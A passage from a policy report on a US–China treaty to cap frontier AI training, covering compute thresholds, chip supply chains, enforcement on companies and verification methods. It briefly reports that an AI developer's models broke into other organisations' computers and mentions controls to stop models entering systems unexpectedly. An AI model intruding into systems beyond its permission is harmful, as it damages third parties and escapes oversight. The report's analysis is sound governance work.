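| 10<sup>26</sup> or more | 2 | 2 | United States (2) |

At the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold, one fewer state had built AI models than had built nuclear weapons by 1964. The French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco drop out when the threshold triples, and the Chinese developers drop out at 10<sup>26</sup>. The count is rough. Eight OpenAI and Google models appear only in the first row because Epoch had no numerical estimate for them, though including them in lower rows would not add a state. Another 22 models might also have passed 10<sup>25</sup>.

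The number of models above any fixed compute threshold also grows. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If so, about as many models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in early 2027 as exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> in mid-2025. This tenfold rise over eighteen months fits Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

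Negotiators could raise the threshold every year so that it continued to cover only American and Chinese developers, but they would then be exempting models as large as those they had thought worth restricting when they signed. A low threshold would also cover developers in other countries. Developers in at least four states had passed the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft by mid-2025, so the United States and China would need other governments' help from the start.

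Size is also an imperfect guide to ability. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the largest training run that Epoch knows of. Yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The same two countries still lead when developers are ranked by ability. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs led Chinese ones by six to nine months. The five leading developers whose computing power Epoch tracks are all American-owned, although one, Google DeepMind, is based in London.

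### Shares of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate of who has the chips, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

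Counting by owner gives a similar result. Epoch AI attributed 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, about a third of the country's total. Including them would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8 per cent.

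In May 2026, *The Economist* put the United States and China's joint share of frontier computing power at 90 per cent. Epoch's customs figures add up to 82 per cent. Carnegie Endowment (2026) places almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in the United States in May 2025, so a joint share of 90 per cent would require China to have about 15 per cent. That is possible, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. A range of 80 to 90 per cent is safer than either estimate alone.

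The joint share is higher still for frontier training. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch's database and found that the two countries accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026. Most AI chips, however, are used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A treaty that monitored only those developers would miss a large stock of chips that could be redirected to training.

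Most of this joint share is American, and the gap is growing. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped that much computing power in the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Private investment is even more uneven. It reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, excluding state funding, according to Stanford's latest AI Index as reported by Fortune (2026). China's claim to a role in drafting therefore rests mainly on how close its models are to the frontier. Even with a tenth of the world's compute, China would be the first to overtake the United States if the United States stopped frontier development alone.

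### The four suppliers

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan train few or no frontier models, but they supply hardware that the countries training those models depend on. Each of the four could slow the supply of new chips but could not switch off chips already running.

Taiwan could act fastest. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, also takes place in Taiwan for nearly all advanced AI chips. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* (2026), an anonymous map of the industry, estimates that a chip takes four to six months to get from wafer to working data centre, so a Taiwanese embargo would hurt within about half a year. Taiwan's leverage works mostly against China, because Taiwan needs American protection and Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed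 to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

Dutch leverage takes longer to have an effect. The Dutch government can refuse export licences for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, as PauseAI's *AI Chip Supply Chain* notes. A refusal today would stop a factory from expanding some years from now, but existing factories would keep working for as long as they could maintain their machines.

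Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. A shortage of this memory holds back Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. South Korea is also exposed, because SK Hynix has plants in China and was negotiating licences for equipment there in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US*.

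Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that every advanced chip factory uses, and some of the machinery those factories need. Japan used this leverage in 2019, when it tightened controls on photoresist exports to South Korea during a political dispute. The controls pushed Korean companies to look for other suppliers.

A government does not automatically control a company that has its headquarters or factories in the country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which surveys 47 countries and territories, reports that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four such activities, while its own companies account for one.

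All four governments are US allies or partners, so Washington could probably persuade them to withhold chips from states outside a treaty. Beijing would then be relying on US allies and partners to enforce the treaty fairly.

### How control leaks

Two governments that control nearly all frontier training today could still lose control of what it produces.

The two states lose control of frontier AI fastest when developers publish model weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In hacking ability, the gap is six to seven months, and the leading open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers anywhere can train such a model further at a fraction of the original cost. China could prevent much of this with future models by restricting publication, but it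 would be giving up an export success. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread.

Developers can also copy a model without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires only a customer's access. This helps followers catch up far more than it helps anyone move ahead, because the answers reflect only what the stronger model can already do. If the leaders halted but kept selling access, followers could close most of the gap through distillation and would then slow down.

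Better algorithms make training cheaper for everyone. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold every 2.1 years. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when a treaty is signed would take 10<sup>25</sup> about two years later and 10<sup>23</sup> after a little over six years, a level at which training costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

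Computing power also crosses borders, through chip shipments and rental. Epoch AI's trade analysis found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally permitted when Epoch AI studied smuggling in April 2026. The United States tightened those rules in November.

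A small fraction of the chips smuggled into China would be enough for a frontier training run. By Scher and colleagues' conversion, 16 H100 chips perform about 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week. At that rate, 66,000 H100s, a tenth of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling into China, could match Grok 4's training in about twelve weeks. They would cost about $2 billion at 2025 prices. Running that many together takes a large data centre and skilled engineers, but a rich state outside the treaty could plausibly obtain both.

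### Six months, or a couple of years

Scher and colleagues put the delay at about six months for a Chinese company after an American pause, and at a couple of years for the next competitor after an unenforced joint pause. For both figures they cite a 2025 comparison of countries by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and they do not present a calculation of their own.

Newer evidence supports the first figure. Wang's range is six to nine months, and Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models lagged by several months or more. The second figure is harder to defend, because it depends on several assumptions:

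- The gap between released models is the real gap. If companies hold back stronger models, it is longer.
- An outsider starts from its own best model, without downloading a better one or copying its outputs.
- The outsider keeps up the pace at which the leaders used to advance, although it has far less compute and the leaders have stopped publishing new ideas for it to use.
- It can still buy or rent chips after the halt.
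- Neither of the two powers cheats.

If an outsider is *g* months behind and advances at *r* times the leaders' former pace, it reaches the halted frontier after *g* / *r* months.

| Outsider's starting gap | At half the leaders' pace | At the same pace | At twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, from its own models | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| One year | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
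| Four months, from an open-weight model | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |

Open weights therefore undermine the estimate more than a faster pace does. An outsider that downloaded the best open-weight model would start four months behind, and even at half the leaders' pace it would catch up in eight months, a third of the time Scher and colleagues allow.

But outsiders could progress at much less than half the leaders' pace. The leading companies have found better algorithms partly by using a lot of compute for experiments, as Transformer describes, and outsiders have little compute. The rest of the world has received about 18 per cent of AI compute since 2022. That compute is divided among many states, and some of it is in data centres that American companies own. At a tenth of the leaders' pace, closing even a four-month gap would take more than three years. Withholding chips from outsiders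 would therefore help a two-power halt more than their share of the world's compute suggests.

Catching up also differs from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far the frontier is from superintelligence. If it is still years away, an outsider that reached the halted frontier would have to do the remaining research without a leader to copy. If it is close, even a two-year delay leaves little time to solve the safety problems that are the reason for the halt.

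### How long the coverage would last

On the day it was signed, a US–China text with a threshold near the frontier would cover nearly all known frontier training and 80 to 90 per cent of AI compute. The existence of many AI developers is therefore not a good reason to reject a draft by the two powers, at least for a treaty about the largest models.

The coverage would then shrink at a speed that depends on the terms. If the text capped training at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but did not restrict algorithms, open weights or foreign chip sales, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be enough to reach the same ability after about two years. Companies in France and Saudi Arabia had already trained at that scale by mid-2025. The NPT took effect two and a half years after the superpowers tabled their drafts, and over that period the computation required would fall by a factor of almost 16. By the time an AI treaty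 that moved at the same speed took effect, it would no longer control who could build systems as capable as the best ones at its signing.

The decay would be slower if the two governments also stopped new open-weight releases and controlled chip exports, since outsiders would lose both their best starting point and their hardware. But the two governments could control the hardware only with help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Besides those four, France and Saudi Arabia would have to join early because of their developers, the United Kingdom because of Google DeepMind, and Malaysia because of the chips that pass through it. That makes about eight other governments, and the rest of the world could join later.

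## Whether governments can bind the companies that build the models

When American and Soviet officials drafted the NPT in the 1960s, their governments owned the weapons. Private contractors worked on American bombs, but on federal orders, and until 1964 US law did not let a company own the enriched uranium or plutonium inside them. Frontier models, by contrast, belong to firms such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap training, the agreement's effect would depend on their power to make those firms comply.

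### How a treaty duty reaches a company

A treaty binds states, which then pass laws imposing its duties on everyone under their jurisdiction, including companies. In each state, an agency issues licences, collects reports or sends inspectors, and punishes companies that break the rules. If this system fails, the state is responsible to the other parties to the treaty.

How far a state must answer for its companies' conduct depends on the treaty's wording. Under the general rules of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state does not normally answer for private conduct unless it directed or controlled that conduct, delegated public powers to the people involved, or adopted their acts as its own. It does answer for its own failures, such as not passing a law it promised. If a treaty required each party to "prohibit" training above a threshold,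 and an American lab secretly trained a larger model despite a serious licensing system, the United States might not have broken the treaty. If the text instead made each party guarantee that no such training took place on its territory, the same training run would put the United States in breach.

The consequences of a breach are also limited. The injured state can demand that the breach stop, claim compensation, or, if the breach is serious, suspend its own obligations. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a lawsuit is unlikely. In practice, the main penalty for a breach would be the other side resuming training.

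### Rockets and chemical plants

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including private ones. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. Companies may operate in space, but the state must authorise and continually supervise them.

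In 2017 the American start-up Swarm Technologies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate four very small satellites. The FCC refused because the satellites might be too small to track, but Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. It later paid $900,000 in a settlement. American law still applied to Swarm even though it launched from another country, but the penalty did not remove the satellites from orbit.

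The comparison with space fails because foreign radar can detect a rocket launch, while a training run takes place inside a building that may look the same whatever its chips are doing. States have also barely tested their responsibility for private companies in space. Canada made the best-known compensation claim after radioactive debris fell on its territory in 1978, but the satellite belonged to the Soviet government rather than a company.

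The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer parallel to AI, because it covers a large civilian industry whose products can also serve as weapons. Each party must ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and must apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad. Plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities report to a national authority, which passes the declarations to an international body in The Hague. A plant making phosgene, a poison gas also used to make plastics, must be declared if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year and can be internationally inspected if it produces more than 200. About 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and inspectors make about 240 visits in a normal year. At that rate, a site would wait about twenty years on average, though inspectors visit riskier sites more often.

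China put this convention into domestic law much faster than the United States did. It issued regulations in December 1995, sixteen months before the treaty took effect. The US Senate consented in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not publish its rules for companies until December 1999. For more than two years, the United States was bound to declare its private plants but had no rules requiring them to report. The American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

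The main weakness of the comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention is that chemical companies had little to lose from it. No large chemical firm depended on selling nerve gas, and the treaty let them keep selling phosgene for industrial use. The American industry association lobbied for ratification, partly because trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty could have cost its companies an estimated $600 million a year in sales. By contrast, a ceiling on training would forbid an AI lab from building the next version of its main product.

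### What Washington can do now

The United States now has something close to a licensing system for frontier models, but only a small group can read its rules. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the system covers, who has access to its text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could also prevent a treaty's inspectors from testing American models.

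The system began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order says that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

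Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chip equipment to China, according to Just Security. The department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. Commerce later let specific trusted partners use the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It dropped the licence requirement in a letter of 30 June, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos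 5* (2026).

The legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it "releases" the technology to them. Fable's users get answers but never see its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But its own rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners of every nationality. A company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

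The episode shows that Washington can stop a release almost overnight. It is weaker evidence that Washington could enforce a treaty, because the letter controlled who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training a bigger one.

It also exposed the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society described. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau that can block a model, told members of Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the models' risks. When they asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, according to S&P Global.

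Other companies adjusted quickly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based," as quoted by PYMNTS.

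The voluntary framework that officials completed in August settled little. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the review covers only closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models made by US companies. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky even though it is voluntary. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the text, but the administration was still refusing in November. A secret framework is a poor foundation for a treaty because Beijing could not tell whether Washington was applying it.

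### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

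The six companies later accepted dates, which the White House announced on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the following schedule:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce internal controls, including ones to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
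| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

The dates make it possible to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord sets no penalty if it has not. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may not want to risk losing the client. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation. The same day's news gave a reason for doubt, with Basu citing a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started to break into other organisations' computers.

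The accord could still save time later, because a law passed by Congress to carry out a treaty could give the same auditors legal duties and make them report to the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

California has gone further than the federal government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how the state is implementing its 2025 frontier AI law, which covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The law requires these developers to report serious safety incidents and the largest ones to publish their safety plans. American companies are therefore already subject to a legal training-compute threshold, but a developer that crosses it has to make disclosures and may keep training.

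### What Beijing can do now

China requires developers to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before they offer it to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer assesses its own model and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national registration.

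The tests mostly concern what a model will say. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should show that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer, and the first risks on the standard's list are political. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. China's registration system therefore has the same gap as the American controls, because a lab could train a very large model for its own use without registering it.

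The Communist Party has other ways to control a company. Chinese law requires firms to accommodate Party organisations, and state-linked funds hold 1 per cent stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. Regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, two days before it was due to raise about $35 billion. In 2021 they had app stores remove the ride-hailing company Didi, and a year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). A Chinese AI company would almost certainly obey an order to stop a training run.

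Chinese officials would have more trouble deciding when to give the order. No single body can both evaluate frontier risks and act on its findings, a gap that Asia Society also identified. The internet regulator can keep a service off the market but specialises in content, while Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for dangerous abilities but cannot ban them. The gap matters more for a conditional treaty, which requires officials to recognise danger, than for a ceiling on computation, which requires them to count chips and hours.

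### A training ban, from signature to data centre

Suppose the two countries ratify a treaty banning training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An American company and a Chinese company each have a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These chips perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a week, by Scher and colleagues' conversion, so either company would cross the limit on the twelfth day of a run. Annual declarations, which work for chemical plants, would come too late. Both governments would need to approve large runs before they began.

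In the United States, the treaty alone would probably not bind AI companies. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to apply them. Prosecutors also need a statute to bring criminal charges. Congress would therefore have to define a training run and decide whether several smaller runs on the same model count as one. It would also have to cover cloud providers, since companies often rent the chips they use for training. Inspectors would need the owner's consent or a warrant, as they do at American chemical plants.

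The Commerce Department would then write detailed rules, and companies could challenge them in court. If this took as long as it did for the chemical convention, the rules would appear 32 months after the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 19 over those 32 months. A training run at the limit could then produce a model as capable as one that would have needed almost 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the start. Congress could avoid most of this delay by passing the law before ratification.

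The penalty would also have to outweigh what a company could gain by breaking the law. If an illegal model were worth $2 billion to a company, the government had a 50% chance of catching the company, and the company could keep the model even if caught, a fine would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Congress could instead order the company to delete the model, a remedy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used against companies that trained algorithms on improperly collected data.

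In China, the government could issue regulations before the treaty took effect, as it did for chemicals. It would have to name a responsible body, because the internet regulator's registration rules do not cover training. That body could order a company to get approval for large training runs, and the company would have little chance of fighting the order in court. Local governments that had subsidised the data centre and wanted it used would be more likely to resist. If the company trained its model on rented chips in Malaysia instead, Beijing would have to use its power over the parent company or ask the Malaysian government for help.

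Outsiders would find it harder to know whether China had kept its promise. Beijing could quietly exempt a favoured company, and a Chinese newspaper or court would be unlikely to expose it. Secrets are harder to keep in the United States, where Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's confidential letter to Anthropic four days after the department sent it. American negotiators would therefore need strong inspection rights, which the next section examines. Chinese negotiators would have more reason to insist that Congress pass its law first.

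Research limits would be even harder for the United States to impose. Scher and colleagues would have governments stop work on better training methods, but American courts treat research papers as speech and rarely let the government block publication in advance. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the same protection covers model weights, and proposes building free-speech safeguards into any licensing system from the start.

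### What the companies want

Not all AI companies oppose government control. Even during the June dispute, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. OpenAI was less supportive, accepting the limits on GPT-5.6 but saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A company might accept a treaty more readily than a national law, because a treaty would bind its foreign rivals too.

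Still, companies have weakened rules in both countries. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions before training. The governor vetoed it, and the law that followed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI covered research and development. After companies and scholars objected, the government exempted work that does not reach the public. Investors add to the pressure. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic share prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

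Companies can also threaten to leave. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese officials announced a review of the deal within weeks, so the move had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. An American lab would find leaving harder, because it would need tens of thousands of chips that Washington controls. Its researchers could leave more easily, and a new foreign company that hired them and rented its chips abroad might escape American law almost entirely.

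Labs could also set limits among themselves, but they would need a common measure of how capable a model is. One candidate is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4.

Perplexity would be a weak basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, and labs could easily game it. A perplexity limit would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A treaty that used perplexity would have the same problems, and inspectors would need access to the model to measure it.

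An agreement among labs could take effect much sooner than a treaty, but a lab could leave it whenever a rival pulled ahead. Such an agreement might also be illegal, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The FTC, which helps enforce that law, may be sympathetic, since its chairman co-leads Trump's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Chinese labs would have no duty to follow the American limits. A US–China treaty could solve both problems if Congress wrote the agreed limit into law and Beijing imposed the same limit on Chinese companies.

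## Whether checks designed for two rivals would work for many parties

Neither government is likely to cap its own training for long unless it can tell whether the other has done the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on being able to verify compliance. Two surveys describe the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that one could still expose a violation if another failed.

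### What inspectors would have to show

In Baker and colleagues' framework, a government declares its large clusters of chips and how it uses them. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place, that the treaty allows it, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large cluster is missing from the list. A government that meant to cheat would try to evade the weakest of these four checks. If three had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a violation and the fourth had a 30 per cent chance, inspectors would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching a careful cheat.

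The lower the treaty's compute limit, the more precise the checks must be. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. Suppose inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95 per cent of that time. By Scher and colleagues' conversion, the other 360,000 chip-hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is over the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> but only about an eightieth of what a run of 10<sup>26</sup> needs.

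The same is true of hidden sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000. A cluster of 1,000 would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about twelve days, but would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Inspectors could therefore police a high ceiling far more reliably than a low one. Baker and colleagues cover only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, or roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and above, so their findings give less support to a ceiling as low as the draft's.

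### Which methods are ready

The simplest method is to send inspectors to a declared data centre, where they count the chips, compare them with a register and install cameras to show that none leaves. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

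Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but the two sides would first have to build one. The two sides could also limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Other methods record the data passing between chips, measure their power use, or rely on security features inside the chips to log their activity.

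People are another source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and in a project of that size somebody might report a violation or reveal one in an interview. Intelligence agencies would already be looking for violations. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the quickest to start, but cannot say how reliable they would be. Automation could weaken them, because fewer people would know what a lab was doing.

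The table's estimates in years come from Scher and Thiergart, and its judgements on sensors and on people come from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners, with inspectors counting them | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Less than 2 years |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Feasible with minor changes to existing equipment |
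| Secure processor fitted beside each chip | 1–2 years to develop, plus a year to produce and install |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Strong monitoring built into new AI chips | 3–5 years, plus more than a year to replace old chips |
| Network and power sensors outside the chips | Unsolved technical problems; might need millions of devices |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence | Available with little preparation; reliability unclear |

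The estimates in years date from November 2024 and measure development time, so the remaining time shrinks only if somebody does the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and expected them to take another two to five years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the first survey still warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It adds that AI's abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, which would hurt a conditional treaty most.

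*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests gaining experience through export controls, for example by using video inspections to check whether restricted chips are where they should be. Governments could start this long before any treaty talks. But Beijing might be slow to trust tools that Washington developed to enforce controls against China.

### The inspection rules in the draft treaty

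Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility the government has declared. Parties have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find, list and gather these chips, and must update the list at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, they must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Declared sites are monitored continuously. If the technical body decides it cannot tell whether chips are being used for something forbidden, the owner must switch them off.

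The draft's timetable conflicts with the 120-day deadline. Under the timetable in Appendix D, governments would be monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but would have until the second year to cover clusters of 16 to 100. If this forecast is right, a party with many small clusters would be in breach for a year or more even if it acted in good faith. Staggered legal deadlines, which Scher and colleagues mention as an alternative, would solve the problem.

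The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host government must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no party has to accept more than 20 a year. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspection article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

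If either founder used its veto, the other would have to rely on routine monitoring and its own intelligence services. Article X provides for this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, which can draw on everything the technical body learns. All parties also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

### When the inspectors work for two governments

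Two rivals can enforce inspections by reciprocity. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same outside one in Magna, Utah. If Moscow had expelled the Americans, Washington could have sent the Soviet inspectors home.

A later party to the AI treaty could not retaliate in this way. Suppose a French company wants to train a medium-sized model, which requires an American and a Chinese signature. Inspectors from both countries must first visit its data centre and check its training code. France cannot block American or Chinese companies in return, although they are the French company's main competitors. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they could still remember useful ideas they saw.

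Officials from the two founders could also interview French researchers and place auditors in French organisations. The draft allows for technology that would let the Council disable chips remotely. Each founder could use its veto to protect its own chips, but France could not.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to expose Chinese violations, and China to expose American ones, because each would have an interest in doing so. This depends on the two remaining suspicious of each other, and fails if they quietly agree that both may exceed the ceiling.

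A system that relies on the two rivals to check compliance also fails if they wrongly accuse another party. In early 2003 the United States insisted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons programme, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported finding no evidence of this. The inspectors were right, and although the United States invaded anyway, other governments had an independent finding to weigh against the American claim.

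Trust in equipment is also hard to pass on. American and Chinese engineers might examine a monitoring device until each side was satisfied that the other had not tampered with it, but Brazil would still have to worry that either of them had. Publishing the design would let Brazilian engineers examine it too. But Baker and colleagues warn that openness could help cheats, so the two powers might prefer to keep the details secret. Later parties would then have little reason to accept the device.

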